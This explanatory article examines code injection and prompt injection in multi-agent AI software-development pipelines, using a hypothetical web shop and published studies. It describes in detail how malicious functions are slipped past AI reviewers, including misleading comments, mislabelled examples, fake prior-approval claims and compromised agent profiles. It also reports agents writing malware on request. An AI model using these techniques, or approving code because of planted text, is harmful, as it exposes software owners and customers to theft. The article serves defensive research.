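# Code injection and trust boundaries in multi-agent AI software development

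## How teams of AI agents write software, and where an attacker can enter

In multi-agent software development, several AI agents work on one programming job, each with its own role. One agent breaks the request into tasks, another writes the code, and others review and test it before release. The agents pass code and messages to one another, much of which the recipient cannot check. This security problem is older than AI, since human programmers also trust their colleagues and tools. But agents take instructions in plain language, so an attacker can redirect one without finding a technical flaw. A team of agents can also go from request to running program without a person reading the code.

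### The parts of an agent team

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when somebody gives it a role, a set of tools and permission to act in several steps. A tool is a function that the model can call to affect something outside itself, such as by editing a file, running a command or fetching a web page. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also includes memory of earlier turns in the definition of an agent. To use a tool, the model writes a request. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. The harness also delivers messages between agents. An orchestrator is the agent that divides a task among the others and decides which one acts next.

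A development pipeline is the sequence of roles that turns a request into running software. For example, the owner of a small web shop might ask a team of agents for a catalogue, a basket and a checkout page. A planner, which is the orchestrator here, splits the request into tasks. A coder writes the checkout page, a reviewer reads the code and either approves it or sends it back, and a tester runs it against test cases. Finally, an automated release job, which has the password to the shop's server, puts the approved code there.

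Suppose an extra function in the checkout code copies each customer's address and card number to a stranger's server. Customers can still pay and the tests still pass. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) saw the same effect in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* when they slipped a data-stealing function into agents' code. The programs solved about as many test problems as they had without it.

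Some teams run their agents in a fixed order. In others, the orchestrator chooses the next agent based on each report it receives, which lets the team recover from errors but also means that the reports influence what the team does. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the status reports and error messages that the team uses to coordinate. In the web shop, the checkout code is data, and the tester's note that all tests passed is metadata. An attacker who cannot change the code may still be able to influence the team by faking the note.

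Such products are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a main agent that starts specialised subagents in parallel, waits for them and merges their results into one answer. Codex comes with a "worker" for implementation and an "explorer" for reading code, and users can add their own, such as a reviewer that looks for security faults and missing tests. OpenAI explains on a companion page that splitting the work helps because test logs and exploration notes crowd the main conversation and make a long session less reliable. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, the developer Simon Willison noted the subagents' general release in March 2026 and considered the pattern widely supported among coding agents by then.

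Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has subagents too, along with a looser form of agent team that is still experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a team as a lead, several teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. A subagent mostly reports back to the agent that started it, whereas teammates write to each other directly and pick up tasks on their own. Each teammate receives a starting prompt from the lead but none of the lead's earlier conversation with the user, so it knows what the user wants largely from what another agent has told it.

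### Code injection and prompt injection

Code injection here means placing malicious code, such as the card-copying function, in the material an agent team works on, so that it ends up in the software or runs during development. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an agent reads as data, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the contents of files and the results of its tools as one sequence of text, without a reliable separation between instructions and data. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker rather than the victim and tries to talk the model into producing harmful output.

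Either attack can turn into the other. For example, an attacker might post a bug report for the web shop that includes a request for the checkout page to send a copy of every order to a certain address for "analytics". If the coder takes this for a requirement, it writes the malicious function itself. Because the attacker supplied no code, a scanner looking for known malicious code in the incoming text would find nothing.

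Code can also become an instruction. Programmers leave comments in code, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. An attacker who has put the card-copying function into a file can add a comment above it claiming that the function is switched off and needs no attention. The comment has no effect on the running program, but the reviewer is a language model that reads comments along with the code, so the false comment can work as an instruction to approve it. A defence that treats code and instructions as separate streams will miss both conversions.

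### Trust boundaries and confused deputies

A trust boundary is a point where information passes from a source with less authority to an agent with more, and should therefore be checked. The web shop has several. One is between a stranger who files a bug report, with no authority over the shop, and the coder that reads the report and can change the shop's code. Another is between the coder, which cannot publish anything, and the release job, which receives the approved code and can publish it.

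Claude Code guards messages between teammates much more closely than it guards plans. When one teammate writes to another, the harness labels the message as coming from another Claude session and not from the user, and a teammate cannot consent on the user's behalf. A teammate told to plan before it acts sends its finished plan to the lead, and Anthropic has the harness approve the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, so the automatic approval is not a vulnerability in itself. But someone who later sees the approved plan in the log may well assume that an agent reviewed it.

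A check at one boundary also does little to protect the next. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tool use and coordination between agents, each with its own trust boundary, and argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This claim is nearly true by definition, and real attacks often cross layers, but it is still a valid warning against relying on one good filter.

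Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the kind of failure that occurs at these boundaries. It tells a story, which Hardy called nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

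Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A program in this position is a confused deputy, which uses its own authority to do what someone without that authority wants. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users could then give the compiler only the rights they already had.

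Agents easily become confused deputies. The web shop's coding agent has permission to change the checkout page and the author of a bug report does not, but if the agent acts on the report, the author has in effect used the agent's permission. With several agents, the source of the request also gets lost. Triedman and colleagues apply Hardy's term to the case where one agent reads hostile content and passes the request on in its own report, so that to the orchestrator it looks like output from a trusted agent. It would help to keep provenance, a record of which source a piece of text or code came from that stays with it as it moves through the system, but an agent's summary of five documents usually keeps no such record.

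### Where an attacker can enter

Attackers have at least seven ways into the web shop's pipeline, and each depends on something different that the team takes on trust.

| Entry point | What happens in the web shop | What the team takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The person ordering the shop asks for a hidden function along with the visible ones | That a requirement is legitimate because the user gave it |
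| A team member | An attacker controls the coder or the tester | That every teammate works for the owner |
| A message or report | A false note tells the planner that the security review is complete | That reports describe what took place |
| A running service | The payment service returns an error message with a harmful "fix" in it | That a service's advice about its own errors is sound |
| An instruction file or package | A rules file in the project, or a library the shop uses, carries the attacker's text or code | That project files express the owner's wishes and that packages do only what they advertise |
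| A public issue | A stranger files a bug report with instructions inside | That a bug report only reports a bug |
| Existing code | Somebody alters stored code, or the coder copies an old insecure routine | That code already in the project is safe to keep and imitate |

These entry points require very different levels of access. An attacker needs access to the system or to the model behind an agent to take over a team member, but only a free account to file a public issue on an open project. Existing code may contain a weakness without any attacker's involvement, because a careless programmer could have left it there years earlier.

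Instruction files need particular attention because a single file can reach many agents. Each Claude Code teammate loads the project's instruction file when it starts, so text in that file reaches every agent without their having to pass it on. In Codex, a project can also contain files that define agents, including the reviewer's standing instructions, so someone who can edit the project may be able to rewrite the instructions of the agent meant to catch them. Such files can also lead Codex to start more agents. According to OpenAI's documentation, in May 2026 Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI also allowed delegation when the instructions of a project or a skill (a reusable set of instructions for a type of task) called for it.

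OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that coding agents take in context from the repository and the network, and that prompt injection can arrive with it. Attackers have already used this route. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 used the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages.

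OWASP also has a list of ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) puts hidden instructions under "Agent Goal Hijack", poisoned components under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" and forged messages under "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, puts unsafe code that agents write or run without proper isolation or review under "Unexpected Code Execution". The categories describe kinds of failure, so a single attack on the web shop could fall under three of them.

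### From arrival to execution

Getting material into the pipeline does not yet harm anybody. Four stages separate a planted sentence from a stolen card number. Take the bug report again:

- Reach: the planner reads the report and passes its text to the coder, so the injected material has arrived at another agent.
- Adoption: the coder acts on it and writes the card-copying function.
- Survival: the function is still there in the final code, after review and testing.
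- Execution: a customer pays, and the function runs.

The stages usually come in this order, but they don't have to. The tester runs code to test it, so a malicious function may execute and do damage on the tester's machine even if the reviewer later deletes it. A function that no other part of the program calls can also stay in the finished shop for years without ever running.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieved a stated goal. The rate depends on which goal they choose. Suppose that in 100 trials of the bug report, the text reaches the coder 80 times, the coder writes the function 40 times, the function stays in the code 20 times and it runs 10 times. For the same attack on the same team, a laboratory that counts the times the coder writes the function will publish a success rate of 40%, and one that counts the times it runs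 will publish 10%. Someone comparing only the two rates could wrongly conclude that the second laboratory had tested a team four times as safe.

The starting point matters as much as the finish. As long as the stages come in order, the chance of execution is a product:

$$P(\text{execution}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{adoption} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{survival} \mid \text{adoption}) \times P(\text{execution} \mid \text{survival})$$

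With the numbers above, this is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. An experimenter who writes the malicious function directly into the coder's output skips the first two factors, and might therefore report 50% survival when the full path from the bug report gives 20%.

Published studies differ in what they count as success and where the attack enters, so the same success rate can describe different events. Triedman and colleagues count a success when malicious code runs. They report that a hostile web page achieved this in 45 to 64% of trials on three open-source agent frameworks in 2025, averaged across the models they tested. Bowers and colleagues state a goal that includes execution, but they measure survival, meaning how often the malicious function remains in the team's output. In the basic version of their attack, nothing calls the function, so it would not have run. They also insert it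 after the coder has finished, whereas a web page first has to get its message past the agent that reads it.

A low success rate against a defence can also mislead if the attack was not designed with that defence in mind. An attack that was is called an adaptive attack. Bowers and colleagues added an agent whose only task was to look for security problems, and an attack designed without knowledge of the agent had a success rate of 0%. When they planted comments containing mislabelled examples of safe and unsafe code to mislead the agent, the success rate rose to 71.95%. They used small models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1-mini, and current models may resist such attacks better.

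## A malicious function inserted between the coder and the reviewer

A reviewer in an agent team cannot tell from the code alone who wrote it. In the experiment that Bowers and colleagues published in December 2025, an attacker alters an honest coder's work before any other agent reads it. The attacker could be an insider, someone with a stolen login, or someone who can intercept messages between agents. In the web shop, the attacker would need only write access to the folder where the coder saves the checkout page.

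The harness could catch such an edit by comparing the code the coder sent with the code the reviewer received, without relying on a model's judgement. The experiment had no safeguards of this kind, so stopping the function depended on the other agents objecting to it.

### Three teams and one malicious function

The agents worked on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and comes with tests that check whether an answer is correct. Bowers and colleagues built their teams in AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents that exchange messages, and ran each experiment three times. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and two small open models, Code Llama and Mistral, with seven billion parameters each.

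The smallest team had only a coder. The second added a tester, which wrote its own tests and ran the code against them. In the third, a reviewer had to approve the code before it went to the tester. The reviewer's instructions were about correctness and did not mention security. If the reviewer or the tester rejected the code, the coder wrote a new version, for up to three rounds of review and three of testing.

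The attacker's function was meant to read a file of encrypted passwords and send it to an outside address. The attacker added it either to the coder's first answer only or to every answer. The table gives the average percentage of programs in which the function survived. For the team with a reviewer, Bowers and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reviewer approved the code in its final round.

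| Team | Attacker's edits | Code Llama | Mistral | GPT-4.1-mini | Model calls per run, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | One or repeated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | One | 24.39 | 27.44 | 92.48 | 350 |
| Coder and tester | Repeated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | One | 19.72 | 21.54 | 1.42 | 847 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Repeated | 95.73 | 95.12 | 6.71 | 1,153 |

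A coder on its own has no defence, because the edit comes after its only turn. A tester cannot stop repeated edits either, because the malicious function is inserted again into each new version. The reviewer made a large difference with GPT-4.1-mini and almost none with the small models under repeated edits.

The reviewer also added many model calls. Without an attack, the three GPT-4.1-mini teams made 164, 347 and 529 calls, and the extra agents did not make the programs noticeably more accurate. One edit added about two calls per problem, which matches one more round of writing and reviewing. Repeated edits added nearly four, so most problems must have used all three review rounds. Mistral's team made only about 70 more calls under repeated edits than without an attack, which fits a reviewer that rarely objected.

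The attacker does damage even when the reviewer refuses most programs. Under repeated edits, the GPT-4.1-mini reviewer refused about 93% of the programs, yet Bowers and colleagues report that the team solved 95.53% of the problems, so that figure must include refused programs. A team that released only what its reviewer approved would have released about 11 of the 164 programs, and all of them would have contained the malicious function.

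### Why one edit survives more often when the coder is better

In the team with a tester and no reviewer, a single edit survived far more often with GPT-4.1-mini than with the weaker models. The survival rates are close to the percentage of problems that each team solved under the same attack:

| Model | Function survived (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 24.39 | 24.19 |
| Mistral | 27.44 | 30.28 |
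| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.48 | 95.93 |

The tester probably removes the function by accident. The function does not interfere with the rest of the program, so correct code passes its tests with the function still inside, and nobody rewrites it. When the code is wrong, it fails, and the coder writes a new version without the function. The attacker cannot reinsert it because it had only one edit. The two columns differ slightly because the tester used its own tests, while the solved percentage comes from HumanEval's.

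Bowers and colleagues state the reverse in one sentence, saying that a single edit succeeds only if the code fails its first test. Their results contradict this, because the weak coders would then have kept the function most often. The call counts also support the explanation above. A coder and a tester need at least 328 calls for 164 problems, and the GPT-4.1-mini team made 350. The 22 additional calls are enough for about 11 extra rounds of writing and testing, close to the roughly 12 programs per run that lost the function.

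So if the owner of the web shop replaces a weak coding model with a strong one and changes nothing else, the checkout page will be better, but a malicious function slipped into the first draft will also be more likely to stay there. A low survival rate doesn't show that an agent noticed the function. Adding a reviewer to the small models' teams lowered survival after one edit only slightly, from 24.39 to 19.72% for Code Llama and from 27.44 to 21.54% for Mistral. Once the attacker could restore the function after each rewrite, it survived about 95% of the time.

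### Three chances to get past the reviewer

Repeated edits give the attacker several attempts. Suppose the reviewer misses the function with probability $p$ each time, that each review is independent of the others, and that the attacker puts the function back after every refusal. The chance of getting through at least one of three reviews is then

$$1-(1-p)^3.$$

For GPT-4.1-mini, the result for one edit suggests $p = 1.42\%$. The formula then gives about 4.2%, and Bowers and colleagues measured 6.71%.

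The difference may well be due to chance. The paper reports the two results as 1.42 ± 3.50 and 6.71 ± 2.62 without defining the margins, but the numbers fit 95% confidence intervals over three runs. For example, if the function survived 1, 1 and 5 times in the three runs, the result would be 1.42 ± 3.50. The true miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 4.92%, and three reviews at 4.92% would let the function through 14% of the time. The measured 6.71% is well within the range of almost zero to 14%.

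The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, since the same model reads nearly the same code under the same instructions each time. That would make the rate lower than 4.2%. If the reviewer missed the function in the same programs every time, the extra attempts would not help the attacker and the rate would stay at 1.42%. The rate would exceed 4.2% only if the reviewer became more lenient in later rounds, perhaps because it sees that the coder has already revised the code. Three runs are too few to show which of these happens.

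The calculation does not work for the small models. Mistral's 21.54% predicts about 52% after three attempts, but the measured rate was 95.12%. Most of Mistral's first drafts were wrong and were discarded after failing a test, whether or not the reviewer had detected the malicious function. So 21.54% is far below the rate at which Mistral's reviewer missed the function. This matters much less for GPT-4.1-mini, because most of its first drafts passed their tests.

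### A security agent and comments written for it

Bowers and colleagues had expected the reviewer to catch every case, because the function was so conspicuous in such short programs. They then tried a design in which the security agent described earlier read the finished program once, after a coder and a tester had finished. With GPT-4.1-mini, this agent approved 99.19% of clean programs and stopped the plain attack every time. The results with Mistral were equally good. With Code Llama, the agent approved 63.21% of the malicious programs and refused more than a quarter of the clean ones.

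They call this directly comparable to the reviewer's 6.71%, but I would not put much weight on the comparison.

The security agent read a version that included the software library the function needs and a call to the function. The reviewer read the basic version, which had neither. A working function that sends out a password file is arguably easier to recognise as dangerous. The two agents also had different instructions, and the attacker had up to three attempts against the reviewer but only one against the security agent. By the formula above, three attempts alone would raise a miss rate of 2.3% to 6.7%.

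The security agent adds one call per problem, for a total of about 514, compared with 847 or 1,153 for the team with a reviewer. But the lower total leaves out the calls needed to repair the programs it refuses, because the agent only judges the finished program and does not send refused code back to the coder.

Comments in the code made the security agent much less reliable. False statements about the state of the code got the malicious function past GPT-4.1-mini in 2.44 to 43.09% of programs, depending on what they claimed and where they were placed. In the 2.44% case, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the false statement but nearly always rejected the program anyway. The mislabelled examples mentioned earlier worked best, at 71.95%. The agent still caught the function every time when the code itself was scrambled to make it hard to read.

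Mistral resisted the false statements better, with at most 4.67% succeeding, but the mislabelled examples succeeded 86.59% of the time. Code Llama did worst on nearly everything else but resisted the examples best, with 48.37% succeeding. Bowers and colleagues suggest that its poor grasp of instructions may have protected it. This is plausible, since a model has to be fairly good at learning from examples before bad ones can mislead it.

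Some of these comments may have been true. Bowers and colleagues describe the commented versions as variations on the basic function but do not say whether all of them include a line that calls it. If nothing calls the function, a comment that it will not run is correct. The agent should still refuse the program, because a later change could activate the function, but approving it would be a more understandable mistake.

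### Review agents as readers of attacker text

Larger models have since done much better against misleading comments. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. He compared the bare code with the same code plus comments claiming, for instance, that a security team had already approved it. Detection fell by at most about four percentage points and rose by at most five, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate went from 95% to 94%, and GPT-5.2's from 93% to 91.9%.

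Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comments did not reduce detection even by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a 16-billion-parameter model that found only 53% of the vulnerabilities in bare code. Thornton's comments did not include mislabelled examples, the type that worked best for Bowers and colleagues. His programs were also vulnerable rather than malicious, and he wrote the comments in advance without tailoring them to any model. By contrast, *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments tailored to a detector's reasoning suppressed correct vulnerability reports across several detector designs.

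Thornton advises against removing all comments before the review because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%. But that model also scored 89% on code that never had comments, and in the same test Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by about three and four points. His results support testing comment removal on the model in use more than they support a general rule. When models were warned to treat comments as untrusted, the number of vulnerabilities they missed only when the misleading comments were present fell from 14 to 4.

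Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) recommends removing comments from code. The company runs customers' code on its network, and in March 2026 it found scripts with notices addressed to AI reviewers. Its researchers then added such notices to 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and proxies, and tested seven unnamed models. Twenty notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but did not lower detection by any of the three most advanced models. With a thousand notices, most of the models were more likely to flag the scripts than with none.

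Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file, and takes this as evidence that subtle notices work best. File size probably accounts for much of the drop. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models did badly on large files even without notices. They caught 17.6% of the original scripts over 3 MB and 12.3% of those with twenty notices.

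In many projects, a contributor proposes code changes in a pull request, which a reviewer approves or rejects. An attacker who submits code openly this way can also write the pull request's title and description. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that a carefully written description can get known vulnerabilities past automated reviewers.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight review agents whose instructions, like the Bowers reviewer's, did not mention security. It reversed real security fixes to bring back the old vulnerabilities and submitted the results as pull requests with 15 types of misleading description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to fool. Several weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests when the description claimed that somebody had already approved the change, or that another program needed it for compatibility.

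Claims worked less well when the agents could check them against the code. For example, GPT-5.4-nano often rejected a pull request that was described as adding tests but contained none. It could not check an invented earlier approval, which was also the most effective description against GLM-5, an open model. Of the changes that GLM-5 approved because of this description, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with a different one. So GLM-5 could often recognise the problem in the code, but approved the change because of the description.

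Melo and colleagues kept only the cases that at least one of two cheaper agents, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved in a first round. This makes the set harder than average, so these refusal rates do not apply to pull requests in general. The selection also puts those two agents at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Whether an agent reports the deception when it refuses also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the attempted deception in about a quarter of its reviews, and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. In a team like the one Bowers and colleagues built, an agent that refuses without reporting the deception sends the code back as an ordinary correction, and the attacker gets another attempt. Reporting it could stop the process after the first attempt.

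### Malicious code in full-sized projects

A malicious function is easy to spot in HumanEval because each answer is a single short function, and sorting numbers, for example, doesn't require opening a password file. The code for a real online shop routinely reads files and sends customer data to other services, so a malicious function that did the same would stand out less. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that larger projects would make the reviewer's task much harder.

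Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) test deliberately malicious code more realistically in *PRWeaver*. They used Claude Code to build 208 attacks on ten real software projects, including an online ticket shop, and kept only attacks that worked when run and left the project's relevant tests passing. Many of the attacks weakened a check on payments or access instead of adding an obviously foreign function. The researchers then ran six combinations of review software and model on the attacks.

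When one pull request contained the whole attack, detection ranged from 42% for Alibaba's OpenCodeReview with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 79% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best combination used a much newer model than the Bowers experiment but still missed 21% of attacks, compared with the 1.42% that survived one edit in that experiment. Detection also varied with the software around the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 56% of the attacks when run in OpenCodeReview, 61% in GitHub's Copilot Code Review and 67% in Claude Code.

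Splitting an attack across several pull requests left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five points, probably in part because the reviewer had several chances to notice something. Combining each malicious part with a genuine harmless change, under a description that explained both, lowered detection by 10 to 18 points compared with splitting alone.

The amount of code the reviewer read at once had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues mixed the attacks with 24 harmless pull requests and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5 in the three review programs. The detection rate was 50 to 60% when the model reviewed the pull requests one at a time and 16 to 22% when it read them all together. Cloudflare found a similar pattern, with near-perfect detection in files under 500 KB and very low detection above 3 MB. However, Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of its 100 scripts to fit the models' limits, which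 may have removed the malicious part from some of them.

A reviewer can also see the dangerous change and misjudge it. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, two changes to a "trust this browser" feature let a stolen login cookie keep working after the user reset the password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but took them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience, and raised no objection. The reviewer needed to work out what the two changes did together, so a better search for suspicious lines would not have helped.

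Detection rates also leave out false alarms. Wang and colleagues measure only detection and evasion, so a reviewer that objected to every change, including harmless ones, could score well. Bowers and colleagues did test their security agent on clean code, but only on HumanEval answers.

A reviewer can be right to block a change without identifying what is wrong with it. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own reviewer, PRGuard, with the commercial product CodeRabbit on twelve pull requests with real vulnerabilities. Both blocked ten. PRGuard identified the actual vulnerability and supported it with evidence from the code in all ten, while CodeRabbit did so in four. PRGuard's score is inflated because it had originally found these twelve vulnerabilities, but CodeRabbit's result still supports the point.

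When the reviewer refused a single edit in the Bowers experiment, the reason hardly mattered, because the coder wrote a new version, usually without the malicious function. In a larger project, a coder normally corrects the lines that the reviewer complained about and leaves the rest. If the reviewer of the web shop's checkout page objects only to a badly named variable, the coder will rename it, and the card-copying function will still be there in the next round.

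Some review agents can also run commands, which puts the reviewer's computer at risk. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute showed that text planted in an open-source library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program on the user's machine when they were asked to test the library's security. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, thought AI could still be used for defensive work. He blamed the common practice of giving a single agent untrusted text, permission to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a safety classifier to restrain it.

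## Malicious requirements and malicious team members in three development frameworks

In the Bowers experiment, the attacker supplied the malicious code, and the agents only had to notice it. An attacker can also get the agents to write malicious code, either by requesting it as a customer or by controlling members of the team. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on three frameworks for building agent teams. They published the final version in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. They are a different group from Wang, Cheng and Xie, who wrote *PRWeaver*.

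### A malicious customer or a malicious colleague

Suppose the person who orders the web shop wants to steal from its customers. They ask for a catalogue, a basket and a checkout page, then for a function that secretly copies each card number to an outside address. The agents are honest and the user is the attacker, so this is closer to a jailbreak than to prompt injection.

Such an order plainly describes what the malicious part of the program should do, so the agents are not deceived. Wang and colleagues call their method the Implicit Malicious Behavior Injection Attack (IMBIA), but the malicious behavior is hidden only from the people who run the finished program. This half of the experiment therefore mostly measures whether the agents refuse.

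In the other scenario, the user is honest and some of the agents are malicious. Wang and colleagues have in mind systems that combine agents from different companies, with nobody controlling them all. In the experiment, though, a malicious agent uses the same model as its teammates, with the attacker's text added to its profile, the standing description of its role. This is more like somebody editing an agent's definition file in a Codex project than like a hostile company running its own agent, which could use any model.

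The paper's notation makes the difference easy to see. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the team, made up of agents $a_1$ to $a_n$. $P_b$ is the benign requirement, $P_m$ the attacker's text, $S$ the resulting software, and $\oplus$ means adding one text to another. With a malicious user, the attacker's text follows the ordinary order:

$$S = \mathcal{A}(P_b \oplus P_m)$$

With malicious agents, the order is clean and the text sits in the profiles:

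$$a_i' = a_i \oplus P_m, \qquad S = \mathcal{A}'(P_b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}'$ is the team with its compromised members. The attacker can compromise the agents in one, two or all three of the design, coding and testing phases, which gives seven combinations.

The attacker's text has three parts: a one- or two-sentence summary of the malicious task, a more detailed description, and instructions about the code, including snippets. When Wang and colleagues kept only the summary, the rate at which the attack produced working malicious software fell by 33% with a malicious user and by 17% with malicious agents, but stayed above 54%. These drops appear to be percentage points for ChatDev, one of the three frameworks, which would mean falls from 93% to 60% and from 71% to 54%.

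### 480 orders for software

The three frameworks organise their teams differently. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into design, coding and testing phases. Each step is a conversation between two agents, such as a programmer and a reviewer, and only the solution they agree on moves to the next phase.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses documents in place of most conversation. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect turns that into a design, and a project manager divides the design into tasks. An engineer then writes the code and a quality-assurance engineer tests it.

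*AgentVerse* (2023) describes a general-purpose framework with no fixed roles. A recruiter model generates a set of expert agents for the task, the agents decide together what to do, and the team can change depending on how the result is evaluated. Wang and colleagues had to modify the framework so that it saved its code to files.

The benign requirements came from a collection of 1,200 program descriptions by Qian and colleagues, sorted into 40 subcategories. Combining one random description from each subcategory with each of 12 malicious behaviours gave 480 cases. The behaviours include stealing personal data, recording keystrokes, showing adverts, encrypting files for ransom and copying malicious code into other programs. All agents in the main experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

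GPT-4o then read each program and rated it on a four-level scale: no malicious code, malicious code that would fail, malicious code that works but is limited or noticeable, and malicious code that works covertly. An attack counted as successful if the malicious part could execute. Because GPT-4o judged the code by reading it, the success rate measures how often malicious code remained in the program and was predicted to execute.

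Human raters graded 407 of the programs, and GPT-4o's grades matched theirs 86.34% of the time, averaged over the 12 behaviours. Agreement ranged from about 76% for programs that open advertising pages to 97% for programs that display adverts. ChatDev produced all 407 programs in runs with a malicious user, using the older GPT-3.5-turbo-16k because GPT-4o-mini produced too few failed attacks for a useful test. GPT-4o's accuracy on programs from MetaGPT and AgentVerse is unknown. The 14% disagreement rate is also about as large as the smaller differences between the frameworks.

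With a malicious user, the attack succeeded in 93% of cases on ChatDev, 71% on AgentVerse and 45% on MetaGPT. With malicious agents, MetaGPT became the least safe framework, with an attack success rate of 84%, compared with 71% on ChatDev and 45% on AgentVerse. The rates for malicious agents are for the most effective of the seven combinations on each framework.

The attack did not noticeably lower the programs' quality scores, but those scores are weak evidence that the programs worked correctly. The score multiplies the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code resembles the request. A body-mass calculator that gave the wrong answer could still score well. Bowers and colleagues had better evidence, because their programs had to pass tests.

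Some of the 12 behaviours are mild. Three involve adverts, and GPT-4o's grading instructions give any working advert the highest malice rating, the same as covert keystroke recording. A customer may have an ordinary reason to want an advert in a program, and an agent that agrees has arguably done nothing wrong. This hardly affects the ChatDev result, because even if all 120 advert cases succeeded, about 91% of the others must have succeeded too. On MetaGPT, the same assumption would leave a success rate of only about 27% for the more serious behaviours.

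### Why MetaGPT was both the safest and the least safe

Wang and colleagues think MetaGPT resisted malicious users because it gives the user's request only to its first agent, while ChatDev and AgentVerse broadcast it to the whole team. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) similarly describes MetaGPT's original release, in which each role waits for particular outputs from earlier roles and works from those.

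A malicious requirement can still pass down this chain. The product manager's document has a section headed "Original Requirements", which restates the request for the agents that follow. In the example from Hong and colleagues, the restatement is one sentence. If the product manager shortens a malicious order in the same way, it may keep the summary of the malicious task but drop the detailed description and the code snippets. On ChatDev, removing those two parts seems to have lowered the attack's success by 33 points. Lost detail could therefore explain much of the 48-point gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT, but Wang and colleagues did not trace what the product manager passed on.

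Weaker programming ability can't be the main reason for MetaGPT's 45% rate, because MetaGPT with GPT-4o-mini produced working malicious software in 84% of cases when the attacker's text was in the agents' profiles. Comparisons of MetaGPT's and ChatDev's general programming ability also conflict, with each group finding its own framework better. Qian and colleagues found that only 41% of MetaGPT's programs ran, against 88% of ChatDev's, while Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT at 3.9 out of 4 and ChatDev at 2.1.

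Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's 45% success rate against AgentVerse with malicious agents to the framework's repeated group discussions, which prevent a malicious agent from controlling a whole phase alone. Their own results make this doubtful. If honest agents were limiting the attack, it should have worked best with every agent compromised, when no honest agents were left. But its success rate with every phase compromised was below 45%. Some honest agents may have remained, since Wang and colleagues sorted AgentVerse's recruits into phases by their most common job titles, and a recruit with an unusual title might have escaped the attack. Even so, something other than honest agents probably limited the attack.

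Both explanations are conjectures. The experiment shows that the frameworks differ, but they differ in many ways, including their prompts and the number of agents. A direct test would change one feature and keep the rest the same, for instance by having MetaGPT send the request to every agent. Researchers have varied team structure in this way to study accidental errors.

### Where a compromised agent does the most damage

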